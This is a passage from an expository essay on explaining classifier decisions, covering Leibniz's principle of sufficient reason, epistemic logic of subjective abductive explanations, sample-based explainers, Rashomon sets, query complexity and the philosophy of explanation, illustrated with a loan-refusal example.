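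Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who made the principle famous, tried to prove it in the early 1670s. *Leibniz on the 'Justification' for the Principle of Sufficient Reason* sets out his argument. He defined a sufficient reason for a thing as something whose presence ensures that the thing exists, and a requirement as something without which the thing does not exist. Whatever exists has all its requirements. If all the requirements are present, the thing must exist, because otherwise something would be missing, and that would be another requirement. So all the requirements together are a sufficient reason.

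Like the proof for classifiers, Leibniz's argument begins by putting together everything that could matter. The philosopher Robert Adams objected that the argument assumes what it should prove. Someone who rejects the principle of sufficient reason will say that even when all the necessary conditions for a thing are in place, it might or might not exist.

The proof for classifiers has no such gap, because a classifier is by definition a function, with exactly one decision for each complete input. If a clerk tossed a coin to decide applications like Bob's, even Bob's complete description would not guarantee his refusal, and the refusal would have no abductive explanation. The English philosopher Samuel Clarke discussed a similar case in his correspondence with Leibniz, arguing that there can be a good reason to act even when several ways of acting are equally good. For example, suppose a bank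 can afford only one more loan and has two applicants with identical features. It has a good reason to lend to one of them, but the features can't explain why it chose that one over the other. Its choice is not the output of any classifier that uses only those features.

Classifiers also reveal a different weakness in Leibniz's argument. Under f1, an applicant with all three features gets the loan, but none of her features is required. She could do without the permanent job because she has the salary and the citizenship, and without either of those because she has the job. The set of required features is therefore empty, and an empty set is not a sufficient reason for giving her the loan. Leibniz could reply that the whole condition, "a permanent job, or else a good salary and EU citizenship", is required. But this describes the bank's rule and doesn't explain the decision by picking out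 particular features of hers. The deletion proof avoids the problem because it finds a part of her description that is sufficient for the loan, whether or not she could have got it another way.

Leibniz held that every fact has a sufficient reason, but in section 32 of the *Monadology* (1714) he wrote that "most of the time these reasons cannot be known to us". In an earlier dialogue, the *Confessio Philosophi*, he held that it is always possible to give a sufficient reason, "at least for one who is omniscient". The logic of black boxes is consistent with both remarks. Someone who knows the bank's whole rule can always identify an explanation, but for anyone who knows less, there may be an explanation that they cannot identify.

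Bob lacks an explanation for a different reason than the one Leibniz gives, though. Leibniz held that the created universe is actually infinite and that our minds are too limited to follow the reasons for anything in it to the end. Bob is an ideal reasoner with an eight-row table, and he lacks only one fact about the bank's rule.

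## What an agent can still know without a full explanation

Bob cannot name the explanation of his refusal, but he can name a condition that he knows was enough for it. A known sufficient condition is a term that is true of the instance and guarantees the decision under every admissible rule, whether or not it is minimal. In the notation of Liu and Lorini, λ is a known sufficient condition for x if this formula is true:

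λ ∧ □F□I(λ → t(x))

A subjective explanation must also be minimal under every admissible rule.

### Giving up minimality

An agent who knows the decision can always give the complete description of the instance as a sufficient reason. She can shorten it with the usual deletion procedure, dropping a part only when the rest is still sufficient under every admissible rule. Bob can drop only his salary, which leaves "no permanent job and not an EU citizen". The conference author, once she knows that her paper was accepted, is left with "significant, original and anonymous".

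Neither term can be shortened further, but an agent may have several such terms. For example, the applicant with all three features knew that the bank looked at two of them and that either of those two was enough for a loan, but she didn't know which two they were. Any pair of her features is therefore a condition that she knows is sufficient and cannot shorten.

However, the condition may include features that the actual rule does not use. Bob's condition happens to be the objective explanation, because the bank uses f1. If the bank used f2 instead, Bob would reach the same condition by the same steps, and it would include citizenship even though f2 does not use it. He therefore cannot use the condition as evidence that the bank discriminates against foreigners.

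The less an agent knows about the classifier, the longer the conditions he can be sure are sufficient. Suppose Bob knew only that the bank had refused him. Any term shorter than his complete description also covers somebody else, and some admissible rule accepts that person. The only condition Bob would know to be sufficient is therefore his complete description, which tells him nothing about what mattered.

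However, the only fault such a condition can have is redundancy. It is sufficient under the actual rule, so the whole condition or some part of it is an objective explanation. Bob knows that "no permanent job and not an EU citizen" contains an explanation of his refusal, but he doesn't know which part to look at.

The two rules define another classifier, which separates the eight possible applicants into those whom both rules refuse and all the others. Bob knows this classifier completely, and his shortened condition, "no permanent job and not an EU citizen", is an abductive explanation of why it puts him in the first group. The condition therefore explains why, given what Bob knows, an applicant like him is certain to be turned down, which can differ from why the bank turned him down.

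### Lists, disjunctions and shares

Bob can also keep minimality and give up certainty about which term is the explanation. There are several ways of doing this, and they make different claims:

| What Bob states | What he claims | His own case |
|---|---|---|
| a list of possible explanations | each term explains the refusal under some admissible rule, and no other term does | "no permanent job"; "no permanent job and not an EU citizen" |
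| a known disjunction | at least one of the terms explains the refusal under the actual rule | the same two terms |
| a share for each term | the term explains the refusal under this fraction of the admissible rules | one half each |

A list is useful mainly because it lets an agent rule out the features missing from it. Bob's salary appears in neither term, so he knows that it is not part of any explanation of his refusal. He could not have learned this from the sufficient condition he knows alone, because a decision can have other explanations that use different features.

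An agent always knows that at least one explanation on the full list is correct, because every admissible rule has at least one explanation and the list contains it. Sometimes the agent can know this about a shorter list. The applicant who was unsure which two features counted has three possible explanations, one for each feature. She knows that "permanent job" or "good salary" explains her acceptance, because each of the three rules she considers possible uses at least one of them.

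Bob should not merge his two alternatives into a single condition. "No permanent job, or no permanent job and not an EU citizen" describes everyone without a permanent job, and he does not know that the bank refuses all of them. His disjunction means only that at least one of the two statements about the rule is true.

Shares allow finer comparisons. For the author's accepted paper, "anonymous" alone has a share of 1 in 14, while "significant and anonymous", "original and anonymous" and the term with all three qualities have 5 in 14 each. The shares add up to more than one because two of the rules give two explanations each. They are probabilities only if all 14 rules are equally likely, which the author may have reason to doubt. A share also doesn't measure reliability. Of the three terms tied at 5 in 14, only the one with all three qualities is sufficient whichever rule the conference uses.

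### Explainers that see only a sample

Bob knows some general facts about the bank's rule, but many people have only examples, such as a file of past applications and their decisions. Their admissible rules are all those that match the file. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) studies explainers that work from such a dataset. The paper defines an explainer as a function that takes an instance from the dataset and returns a set of terms.

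A term is a weak abductive explanation of a decision if it is true of the instance and every instance in the dataset that fits it has the same decision. A computer can check this in one pass through the dataset, however complicated the classifier is.

A weak abductive explanation based on a dataset may not hold for instances outside it. Suppose Bob's dataset contains only his own refusal and the acceptance of a colleague who differs from him in having a permanent job. "No permanent job" is a weak abductive explanation of his refusal. If he adds the case of an EU citizen with a good salary and no permanent job, whom the bank accepted, it no longer explains his refusal, because the term now also covers an accepted applicant.

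A term that fails the check is not sufficient, because the dataset contains a counterexample. A term that passes is sufficient under at least one rule that matches the dataset, but an agent knows that it is sufficient only if this holds under every such rule. An agent who knows nothing beyond the dataset can therefore be sure of a term only if the dataset contains every instance that the term covers. With 30 yes/no features, a term that mentions ten of them covers 2²⁰ instances, more than a million.

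Amgoud and colleagues define ten properties that one might want an explainer to have:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Every explanation is true of the instance. |
| Validity | No instance in the dataset fits an explanation but has a different decision. |
| Success | Every instance has at least one explanation. |
| Coherence | Explanations of two different decisions never fit the same possible instance. |
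| Irreducibility | If we drop any part of an explanation, the rest fits some instance in the dataset with a different decision. |
| Strong irreducibility | The same, but the instance may come from outside the dataset. |
| Completeness | The explainer returns every term that is true of the instance and has no counterexample in the dataset. |
| Strong completeness | The explainer returns every term that is true of the instance and has no counterexample anywhere. |
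| Monotonicity | Enlarging the dataset never removes an explanation. |
| Counter-monotonicity | Enlarging the dataset never adds an explanation. |

No explainer can satisfy irreducibility and both monotonicity properties if every instance must have a valid explanation, as Bob's file shows. With two applicants in the file, his only irreducible explanation is "no permanent job". Adding a third applicant removes that explanation and replaces it with "no permanent job and not an EU citizen". The second explanation is the objective one under f1, but an explainer restricted to irreducible explanations would have left it out with only two applicants because part of it looked redundant.

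Irreducibility also conflicts with the combination of feasibility, success and coherence. Amgoud and colleagues prove this with a dataset of three instances and two features, A and B. The instance with only A, the one with only B and the one with neither all get different decisions. The only irreducible explanation of the first decision is "A", and the only one of the second is "B". An instance with both features would fit both explanations, but it cannot get two decisions. Completeness conflicts with coherence because a complete explainer must also return "A" and "B". The remaining conflict is between strong irreducibility, which forbids redundant parts, and strong completeness, which requires sufficient terms that contain them.

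Amgoud and colleagues give up irreducibility. They keep success because legislators have recognised a right to an explanation, and coherence because explanations should not contradict one another. They call explainers that have feasibility, success and coherence "coherent explainers", and theirs is the first known family to combine success and coherence when working from a dataset. Bob made the same trade-off when he accepted a possibly redundant condition in order to have an explanation at all.

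Coherence is still weaker than knowledge. Amgoud and colleagues prove that for any set of terms a coherent explainer gives for a dataset, some classifier matches the dataset and makes all the terms sufficient. But the actual classifier may be a different one, and the terms may not all be sufficient for it.

One comparison of several explainers uses a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes, such as mammal and bird. The irreducible explanations include "gives milk" for the antelope and "has feathers" for the crow. No animal in the dataset has both features, but the two terms are compatible, so the explainer that produces them is not coherent. The "irrefutable" explainer keeps only terms that conflict with no other weak abductive explanation. It explains the antelope's classification with 14 of the 16 features, and dropping any one of them would create a conflict. A "surrogate"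 explainer fits a decision tree to the dataset and explains the tree's decisions instead. Its explanation is "gives milk" for the antelope and "has feathers and gives no milk" for the crow.

The surrogate's answers are much easier to read, but they are short because the explainer picked one admissible classifier and treated it as the actual one. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is essentially arbitrary. The 14-feature answer avoids that choice, but it also isn't guaranteed to hold for animals outside the zoo.

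### When some inputs are impossible

Cooper and Amgoud point out in *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* that treating a dataset as the whole table amounts to assuming that every other instance is impossible. But sometimes an agent does know that certain inputs are impossible. Suppose Bob learns that everyone with a good salary and EU citizenship has a permanent job. This rules out the only row on which f1 and f2 differ, so the two rules become the same classifier. Bob now knows that "no permanent job" explains his refusal, although he has learned nothing new about the bank.

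When there are constraints on the inputs, an abductive explanation under the standard definition must guarantee the decision only for the possible instances. Cooper and Amgoud show that this definition admits terms that are sufficient only because of the constraints. In a concrete version of one of their examples, a clinic clears a patient for an X-ray if and only if the patient is not pregnant. "Not pregnant" explains why it cleared a particular man. But because men cannot be pregnant, "male" is also sufficient and counts as a second explanation, even though the clinic's rule does not use sex.

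To exclude terms such as "male", Cooper and Amgoud compare coverage, which is the set of possible instances that a term fits. A sufficient term is a coverage-based explanation if no other sufficient term that is true of the instance covers everything it covers and more. "Not pregnant" passes this test, but "male" fails because "not pregnant" covers all the men and many women too. Cooper and Amgoud then remove redundant parts to get minimal coverage-based explanations. If several of these cover exactly the same instances, they keep only one, which they call preferred.

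Keeping only coverage-based explanations can greatly shorten a list of explanations. Suppose a classifier uses only the last of 21 yes/no features, and that feature is present exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are. For an instance with all 21 features, any ten of the first twenty form an abductive explanation under this constraint, and so does the last feature alone. That makes 184,757 abductive explanations, but only the last feature is a coverage-based explanation.

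The drawback of coverage-based explanations is how much computation they require. Checking that a sufficient term is also coverage-based is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than the co-NP-complete check for sufficiency. For each rival term with wider coverage, the check must show that some possible instance refutes it. With n features, n such checks are enough to find a coverage-based explanation, and making it minimal takes up to 2n more calls to a constraint solver.

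If we compare coverage only within a dataset of m instances, the time needed to find such an explanation grows no faster than m²n², which is feasible for moderately sized datasets. But then coherence fails again. For example, the explanations might be that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so together these explanations imply that it is and is not a mammal.

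### What equally accurate models have in common

Machine learning researchers meet a similar problem when several models trained on the same data are almost equally accurate and yet work differently. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. A Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose error is below a chosen limit. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) found 80 papers with this variety among models as a central theme. They trace part of it to arbitrary choices by developers, such as the random seed used in training.

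A Rashomon set can serve as the set of admissible rules. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) keep only statements about a prediction that are true of every model in the set, just as □F requires F to be true under every admissible rule. They use feature attributions, which are numbers that divide the gap between a prediction and a reference prediction among the features. From these they determine whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction and which of two features mattered more. If the order of two features differs between models in the set, they leave the pair unranked.

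In one experiment, Laberge and colleagues predicted the prices of 1,446 houses from 15 features. They counted a model as good if its error was at most $200 above the lowest achievable. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, the good models' predictions ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. In all of them, the poor overall quality and the very small first floor were among the most important reasons for the low price. The lack of a garage also lowered the prediction in the best-fitting model, but not in some other good models, so they left it out of the explanation.

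Laberge and colleagues also studied COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences scored 6 out of 10, while a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences scored 3. The researchers trained their own models to predict COMPAS scores and kept those within 2% of the lowest loss. Race accounted for part of the gap between the two men in the best-fitting model but narrowed it in other good models. Age widened the gap in every good model and was the most important feature.

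We can learn little from these results about why COMPAS scored the two men as it did. The researchers warn that their models used 7 features, whereas COMPAS uses 137. The models' typical error was also about two points, which is large compared with a gap of three.

The third experiment used census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 decision trees and considered every random forest that combined at least 798 of them by averaging their predictions. The statements that held for all these forests were 54% of those a single model would have supported. Gender mattered very little to any forest's prediction for one woman whose income the forests had badly underestimated. Laberge and colleagues suggest that if she sued a company, it could use this in court to show that none of its models relied on her gender. That would follow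 only if the company's model were one of these forests.

Laberge and colleagues accept a statement only if every model supports it, so 999 models out of 1,000 are not enough. They argue that the remaining model is as acceptable as the others, which is enough to put the statement in doubt. Majority support can also fail to produce an ordering, because one majority of models can rank A above B, another B above C, and a third C above A.

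However, requiring unanimity can exclude true statements. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four features and trained five accurate models of different kinds. In all five, the number of credit inquiries was the most important feature and the length of the credit history was second. Credit utilisation ranked above delinquencies in three models and below them in two, so by Laberge and colleagues' standard we should leave these two features unranked. The majority was right, but the difference was small, with true importances of 25 and 24.

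More data can reduce the disagreement. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) took the three best-performing models for each of five public datasets, trained them on increasingly large samples, and compared their feature attributions. The attributions varied widely with fewer than 128 examples and gradually converged as the samples grew.

The agent's knowledge determines which rules are admissible, and the actual rule is always one of them. A Rashomon set, however, may exclude the model that made the decision, because researchers choose the set's boundary. They typically tailor its definition to their purpose, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) observes. COMPAS probably lies outside the set in the example above. When the model in use lies outside the set, a statement that holds for every good model may not hold for that one.

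The models in a Rashomon set may also disagree about the decision. For one person in the census experiment, the estimated probability of a high income ranged from 0.30 to 0.51, so some forests put it above one half and others below. Bob, by contrast, knows he was refused, so his admissible rules all give that result. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, reduce such disagreement between models by correcting outliers in the data and local biases in the models, and by reconciling pairs of models that differ. This makes decisions more consistent, but it would not help Bob find out which rule the bank already applied to him.

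*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. The objection is serious for someone who wants to learn from a model what makes borrowers default, and research on Rashomon sets often addresses such questions about what the data support. It doesn't apply to Bob, who wants to know which rule the bank used. The bank may have chosen that rule arbitrarily, but it used that rule to refuse him, and other rules that would have served the bank equally well played no part in the decision.

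For Bob's purposes, a good explanation should help him tell the candidate rules apart. Common measures of quality do not reward this, according to *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026). In one of its examples, one linear model gives two features the weights 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Measures that check only the signs and order of the weights give the best score to the same explanation for both models, although the first feature matters more in the first model.

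Bob has a reason to care about the other good models if he plans to apply again, even though the explanation of his refusal depends only on the rule the bank used then. Banks retrain their models, so the bank may judge his next application by a different rule. Ganesh and colleagues report that advice on how to change a decision often fails when another model from the same Rashomon set replaces the original.

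## How new facts and queries make an explanation known

The one fact Bob lacks is how the bank treats an EU citizen with his salary and no permanent job. He could infer it from a general fact about the bank's rule or ask about that applicant directly. Either way, he rules out some classifiers he had considered possible, and the remaining ones may agree on an explanation.

### The learning operator

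To describe such learning, Liu and Lorini add an operator to their logic. The formula [φ]ψ means that ψ is true once the agent has discarded every rule that violates φ. If Φ is the set of admissible rules, the new set is

Φ′ = { g ∈ Φ : φ is true of every instance under g }

This operator deletes whole columns of the table and leaves the set S of instances unchanged. Public announcement logic, the standard logic of learning from true statements, would instead delete each cell where φ is false. The difference matters because deleting instances can change the explanations.

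The operator covers only true information. If φ is false under the actual rule, [φ]ψ is true whatever ψ is, so the logic does not describe an agent who has been misled.

Since φ must hold in the whole column, we have to be careful when we express a fact about one person. If Bob learned t(refuse), he would keep only rules that refuse everybody. He actually learns from his rejection letter that (¬job ∧ salary ∧ ¬EU) → t(refuse). This is trivially true of all other applicants, so it restricts the rule only in Bob's row.

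Liu and Lorini give axioms that turn any formula containing the new operator into an equivalent one without it. For explanations, they yield the following equivalence whenever φ is true of the actual rule:

[φ]□F AXp(λ, x) ↔ □F(□Iφ → AXp(λ, x))

Learning φ would make λ a subjective explanation exactly when the agent already knows that if φ is true, then λ is the explanation. The agent can therefore work out in advance which facts would help her.

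### Bob learns that the rule is biased

Before the bank refused him, Bob had four admissible rules, which differ only on people with a good salary and no permanent job. Lorini calls a rule biased if, for at least one applicant, changing only protected features would change the decision. In his example, EU citizenship is the only protected feature.

| Rule | Good salary only (Bob) | Good salary, EU citizen | Biased? |
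|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | refuse | accept | yes |
| f2 | refuse | refuse | no |
| f3 | accept | accept | no |
| f4 | accept | refuse | yes |

Bob's refusal eliminates f3 and f4. If he then learns that the rule is biased, he can eliminate f2 as well. Only f1 is left, so the classifier is now a white box for him, and he knows that "no permanent job and not an EU citizen" explains his refusal.

Bob could infer whom the bias favours and which applicants it affects without being told, because he already knew that citizenship makes no difference to people with a permanent job, or to people with neither a job nor a good salary. The order of the two facts does not matter. If he had heard about the bias first, he would have been left with f1 and f4, which classify him differently, and learning of the refusal would then have let him rule out f4.

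Bob could also ask the bank how it would treat an EU citizen who is otherwise like him. If the bank would accept that person, the rule is f1. Otherwise, the rule is f2, and "no permanent job" explains why the bank refused him. Either answer gives him a subjective explanation.

### The author learns an explanation but not the rule

The conference author starts with 19 admissible rules. Suppose she learns that being original and anonymous is sufficient for acceptance. She can infer that the system accepted her paper, which has both qualities, and only six rules remain:

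| Anonymous papers that the system accepts | What explains the acceptance of her paper |
|---|---|
| the original ones | "original and anonymous" |
| those that are original, or both significant and clear | "original and anonymous" |
| those that are original or clear (the actual rule) | "original and anonymous" |
| those that are original or significant | "original and anonymous"; also "significant and anonymous" |
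| those that are original, significant or clear | "original and anonymous"; also "significant and anonymous" |
| all of them | "anonymous" |

In Liu and Lorini's example, the author now knows that some or all of "original and anonymous" explains the acceptance. She does not yet know which part, because originality is redundant under the last rule.

If she also learns that anonymity alone is not sufficient, she can eliminate the last rule. "Original and anonymous" is an abductive explanation under all five remaining rules, so it is now a subjective explanation. The classifier is still a black box to her. She cannot tell, for instance, whether it would accept an anonymous paper whose only other quality is clarity, but she does not need to know this to explain the decision on her own paper.

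She also cannot tell whether her explanation is the only one, since there is another under two of the five rules. By Darwiche and Hirth's standard, she is therefore not yet entitled to say that the system accepted her paper "because" it was original and anonymous.

### Known explanations survive further learning

The author need not worry that further facts about the rule will overturn her explanation. Suppose that λ is a subjective explanation, which means that it is an abductive explanation in every column of the table. Whether it is one in a given column depends only on the instances and on the decisions in that column. Learning deletes some columns and leaves the others exactly as they were, so λ is still an abductive explanation in every column that remains. In symbols:

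SubAXp(λ, x) → [φ]SubAXp(λ, x)

As an agent learns more, she can therefore gain subjective explanations but never lose one.

The shortest sufficient condition that an agent knows is less stable. Suppose this time that the bank uses f2. After his refusal, Bob knows that "no permanent job and not an EU citizen" is sufficient, and he cannot safely shorten it. He then learns that the rule is not biased, which eliminates f1, so he now knows that "no permanent job" is sufficient by itself. The longer condition is still sufficient, but he can now safely shorten it.

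The author's explanation is safe because she knows that every shorter term fails, whereas Bob did not know whether a shorter term would work.

### Finding an explanation by asking questions

An agent who can try out a classifier on inputs of her choice can collect the facts she needs systematically. This is especially easy if the classifier is monotone, meaning that raising the value of a feature never lowers the decision. The conference system is monotone, since a paper never suffers from having an extra quality. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, give a procedure that finds an abductive explanation for any such classifier:

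1. Make two copies of the instance, a low copy and a high copy.
2. Choose a feature. Set it to its lowest possible value in the low copy and to its highest in the high copy.
3. Run the classifier on both copies.
4. If the two decisions are the same, leave the copies as they are and omit the feature from the explanation. If the decisions differ, restore the feature's original value in both copies and include it.
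5. Go on until every feature has had its turn.

The procedure calls the classifier twice per feature, so n features take 2n calls. Two copies are enough because the classifier is monotonic. Every combination of values for the omitted features lies between the two copies, so if both copies get the same decision, every combination does too. Without monotonicity, we might have to try every combination. The explanation is also minimal, because no feature can be dropped from it. For each feature in the explanation, letting it vary produced two copies that fitted the rest of the explanation but got different decisions.

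This example applies the procedure to the author's paper, which is significant, original and anonymous but not clear. The actual rule accepts anonymous papers that are original or clear.

| Feature | Qualities of the low copy | Qualities of the high copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| significant | original, anonymous: accept | significant, original, anonymous: accept | omit |
| original | anonymous: reject | significant, original, anonymous: accept | include |
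| clear | original, anonymous: accept | all four: accept | omit |
| anonymous | original: reject | all four: accept | include |

After eight calls, the procedure returns "original and anonymous". An author who already knows her paper was accepted learns something from only two of these calls. She knows the system accepts every high copy, because each is at least as good as her paper. She also knows it rejects the last low copy, which is not anonymous, and the third low copy is the same as the first. The remaining two calls show that originality and anonymity together are sufficient and that anonymity alone is not. These are the two facts that gave her a subjective explanation before.

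Two well-chosen questions would have been enough under any of the 14 rules that accept her paper. She could first ask about an anonymous paper whose only other quality is originality. If the system accepted it, she would then ask about an anonymous paper with no other qualities; if not, she would ask about an anonymous paper whose only other quality is significance.

| First answer | Second answer | Rules left | Subjective explanation |
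|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | 1 | "anonymous" |
| accept | reject | 5 | "original and anonymous" |
| reject | accept | 3 | "significant and anonymous" |
| reject | reject | 5 | "significant, original and anonymous" |

The procedure of Marques-Silva and colleagues also works for numerical features. In their example, a student's final score is either 0.3 times the quiz mark plus 0.6 times the exam mark plus 0.1 times the homework mark, or the mark for an optional research project if that is higher. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 earns an A. One student has 10 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and no project. Lowering the quiz mark to 0 would reduce the grade to a C, and lowering the exam mark to 0 would reduce it to an E. Lowering the homework mark to 0 would leave a score of 9, which is still an A. The two marks of 10 therefore explain the A, and the procedure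 establishes this in eight calls, although there are infinitely many possible combinations of marks.

Almost all the time needed to compute an explanation goes into running the classifier. For a neural network trained on cars' fuel consumption, Marques-Silva and colleagues report that the classifier took 105.90 of 105.92 seconds on average. On a bankruptcy dataset, their procedure needed 24 calls to the classifier per explanation, while Anchor, a popular explainer that samples inputs and does not exploit monotonicity, made 1,217 on average. In 64% of these cases, Anchor's explanation also fitted some input that got a different decision.

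Finding one explanation is much easier than finding all of them. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a monotone classifier's decision has more than half as many explanations as the classifier has features.

### How many questions are needed

Two calls per feature is a modest number, but a classifier may have thousands of features, only a few of which matter to any decision. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, therefore express the number of questions in terms of n, the number of yes/no features, and k, a number such that every instance has a sufficient condition with at most k parts. For the conference system, n is 4 and k is 2. The agent knows k and wants a sufficient condition with at most k parts. The table gives the bounds up to constant factors.

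| What the agent can use | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| questions about a monotone rule, changing one feature at a time | n | n |
| any questions about a monotone rule | k log n | k log n |
| any questions about an arbitrary rule | 2ᵏ · k log n | 2ᵏ + k log n |
| random examples from a monotone rule | 2ᵏ · k log n | 2ᵏ + k log n |

The lower bound of k log n comes from counting the possible explanations. The author had four to tell apart, and each yes/no answer can separate them into only two groups, so she needed at least two questions. In general, any k of the n features might be the ones that matter, so the number of questions must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets of k features. This is roughly k log n when k is much smaller than n.

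Blanc and colleagues' method for monotone rules came fairly close to this bound, needing about k⁸ log n questions. A few months later, Gupta and Manoj's *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (2022) reached it with a simple binary search. To explain an acceptance, the agent lists the features that the applicant has, in any order. She finds the shortest initial stretch of the list that is sufficient for acceptance, halving the range with each question. The last feature in this stretch must be part of the explanation, because the stretch was not sufficient without it. She keeps that feature, discards everything after it, and searches the earlier features for the shortest stretch that is sufficient together with those she has kept. She stops when the features she has kept are sufficient by themselves.

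Each search finds one part of the explanation, so there are at most k searches. With 1,000 features and a k of 5, she needs at most about 55 questions, compared with up to 1,000 if she tests the features one by one. The result is minimal, so it is an abductive explanation.

The explanation need not be the shortest one, however. Gupta and Manoj describe a monotone rule with 20 features that accepts everyone with more than ten of them and refuses everyone with fewer than ten. Of the 184,756 sets of exactly ten features, it accepts only one, and the agent doesn't know which. An applicant with all 20 features has many explanations with eleven features but only one with ten. To have a better than even chance of finding that one, an agent may have to ask more than 92,000 questions. The construction also works for other numbers of features.

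Without monotonicity, even finding a reasonably short sufficient condition can take about 2ᵏ questions. Blanc and colleagues prove this with a rule that accepts only applicants who have a secret combination of values on k features. Any one question has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of matching the combination. Until one does, the agent gets only refusals, and she learns very little from them about which features matter. If k is 20, she should expect to need about a million questions.

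Their method for arbitrary rules takes random examples and crosses out every set of k features for which some example is a counterexample. With enough examples, all the remaining sets are very probably sufficient. However, high probability falls short of knowledge as we have defined it, and a remaining set may contain redundant features. The method also requires the agent to know k, which is a general fact about the rule. An agent without any such fact would have to check every instance that a term covers, as with a dataset. Gupta and Manoj noted in 2022 that the gap between the upper and lower bounds for arbitrary rules had not been closed.

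Monotonicity helps much less if the agent cannot choose her questions. Suppose a bank accepts only people who have all of k particular features. In a file of random applicants, only about 1 in 2ᵏ will have them all, so even a moderately large file may contain only refusals. An agent who can ask the bank about a few cases she chooses may therefore learn more than one who has thousands of past decisions.

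### Deciding whether a known explanation exists

An agent with a white box does not need to query the classifier, but she may need to do a lot of computation. *Certification with an NP Oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a randomised method for agents who have a full description of the rule and a solver for NP problems. The method very probably finds a sufficient condition with at most about k⁵ parts. Deleting features until no more can be removed may leave a much longer condition. For some non-monotone rules, k is only about log n, yet some instance has an abductive explanation that uses a fixed fraction of all n features. Even if the solver answers instantly, finding the shortest or nearly shortest condition for a particular instance remains intractable in the worst case.

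With a black box, an agent may first want to know whether the facts she has are enough for a subjective explanation. Liu and Lorini call this problem "subjective AXp existence":

- Given: a finite list Σ of facts about the classifier, a set S of instances, and the actual instance s₀.
- Question: is there a term that is an abductive explanation of the decision on s₀ under every rule that satisfies Σ?

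Taken literally, this wording would let a term explain an acceptance under one rule and a refusal under another. We can prevent that by including the decision in Σ.

Liu and Lorini do not state the problem's complexity, and no later paper appears to have settled it. But it is easy to work out that the problem is co-NP-complete if S contains every combination of the features and the input lists them all.

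Deciding whether a subjective explanation exists is in co-NP because there is a short proof when none exists. For each term that is true of the instance, the proof lists one admissible rule under which the term is not an abductive explanation. There are as many such terms as rows in the table, so the proof is not much longer than the table, and a computer can check it quickly. In Bob's case, the proof has eight entries, each with f1 or f2 as the rule.

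The problem is as hard as any in co-NP, which we can show by starting from any formula of propositional logic. We give applicants extra features so that each variable of the formula can stand for one kind of EU citizen with a permanent job, and the variable is true if the bank accepts people of that kind. The extra features make no difference for other applicants, and Bob knows what he knew before about those applicants. He also learns that either the bank refuses EU citizens who have a good salary but no permanent job, or its decisions on EU citizens with permanent jobs make the formula true.

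If no assignment of truth values makes the formula true, the bank must refuse the people without permanent jobs, and Bob knows that "no permanent job" explains his refusal. If some assignment does, rules like f1 and rules like f2 are both admissible, and Bob has no subjective explanation. A fast method for checking whether Bob has a subjective explanation would therefore also let us quickly check whether an arbitrary formula can be true, which is the original NP-complete problem.

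If the input lists the features but not the instances, the table can be exponentially longer than the input. The proof that no subjective explanation exists may then also be exponentially long, so this argument no longer shows that the problem is in co-NP.

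## Whether explaining a decision requires knowing the explanation

Suppose Bob tosses a coin to choose between the two candidate explanations of his refusal. He then tells a friend, "The bank turned me down because I have no permanent job and I'm not an EU citizen." The bank uses f1, so he is right, but has he explained the refusal?

The word "explanation" can mean the fact that accounts for the decision, the act of telling someone about that fact, or what the teller or hearer understands. The philosopher Carl Craver draws much the same distinctions in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (2014) and adds a fourth sense, the text in which someone states an explanation.

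The fact does not depend on Bob's coin or on whether he said anything. But Bob does not grasp it, because a lucky guess does not give him a subjective explanation.

Whether Bob's telling counts as explaining is harder to judge. Peter Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), holds that a speaker explains something only if she believes her answer is correct and intends it to make the matter understandable to her audience. Her belief need not be true or amount to knowledge. A doctor who sincerely blames a fever on the wrong infection has explained it, though incorrectly. On this account, Bob has not explained his refusal if he regards his statement as a guess, but he has explained it correctly if he has talked himself into believing it.

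He may still have been wrong to say it. Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert only what they know. Other philosophers think good reasons for believing something are enough, but a coin toss does not provide those either.

The friend can end up knowing more than Bob. If she has only his word, she gets a true belief by luck, as he did. But if she knows what Bob knows and also once saw the bank lend to an EU citizen with a good salary and no permanent job, she can rule out f2 and see that he is right. So someone who doesn't know the explanation can still draw a listener's attention to one that the listener can verify.

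### Explanations as facts in the world

Some philosophers regard the fact as the explanation in the primary sense. Wesley Salmon wrote in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989) that we can take the explanation of an event to be either whatever produced it or the statements that report what produced it. Craver gives the facts priority because we need them to tell good explanatory texts from bad ones. A model may predict a cell's behaviour perfectly and still fail to explain that behaviour if the mechanism the model describes does not exist.

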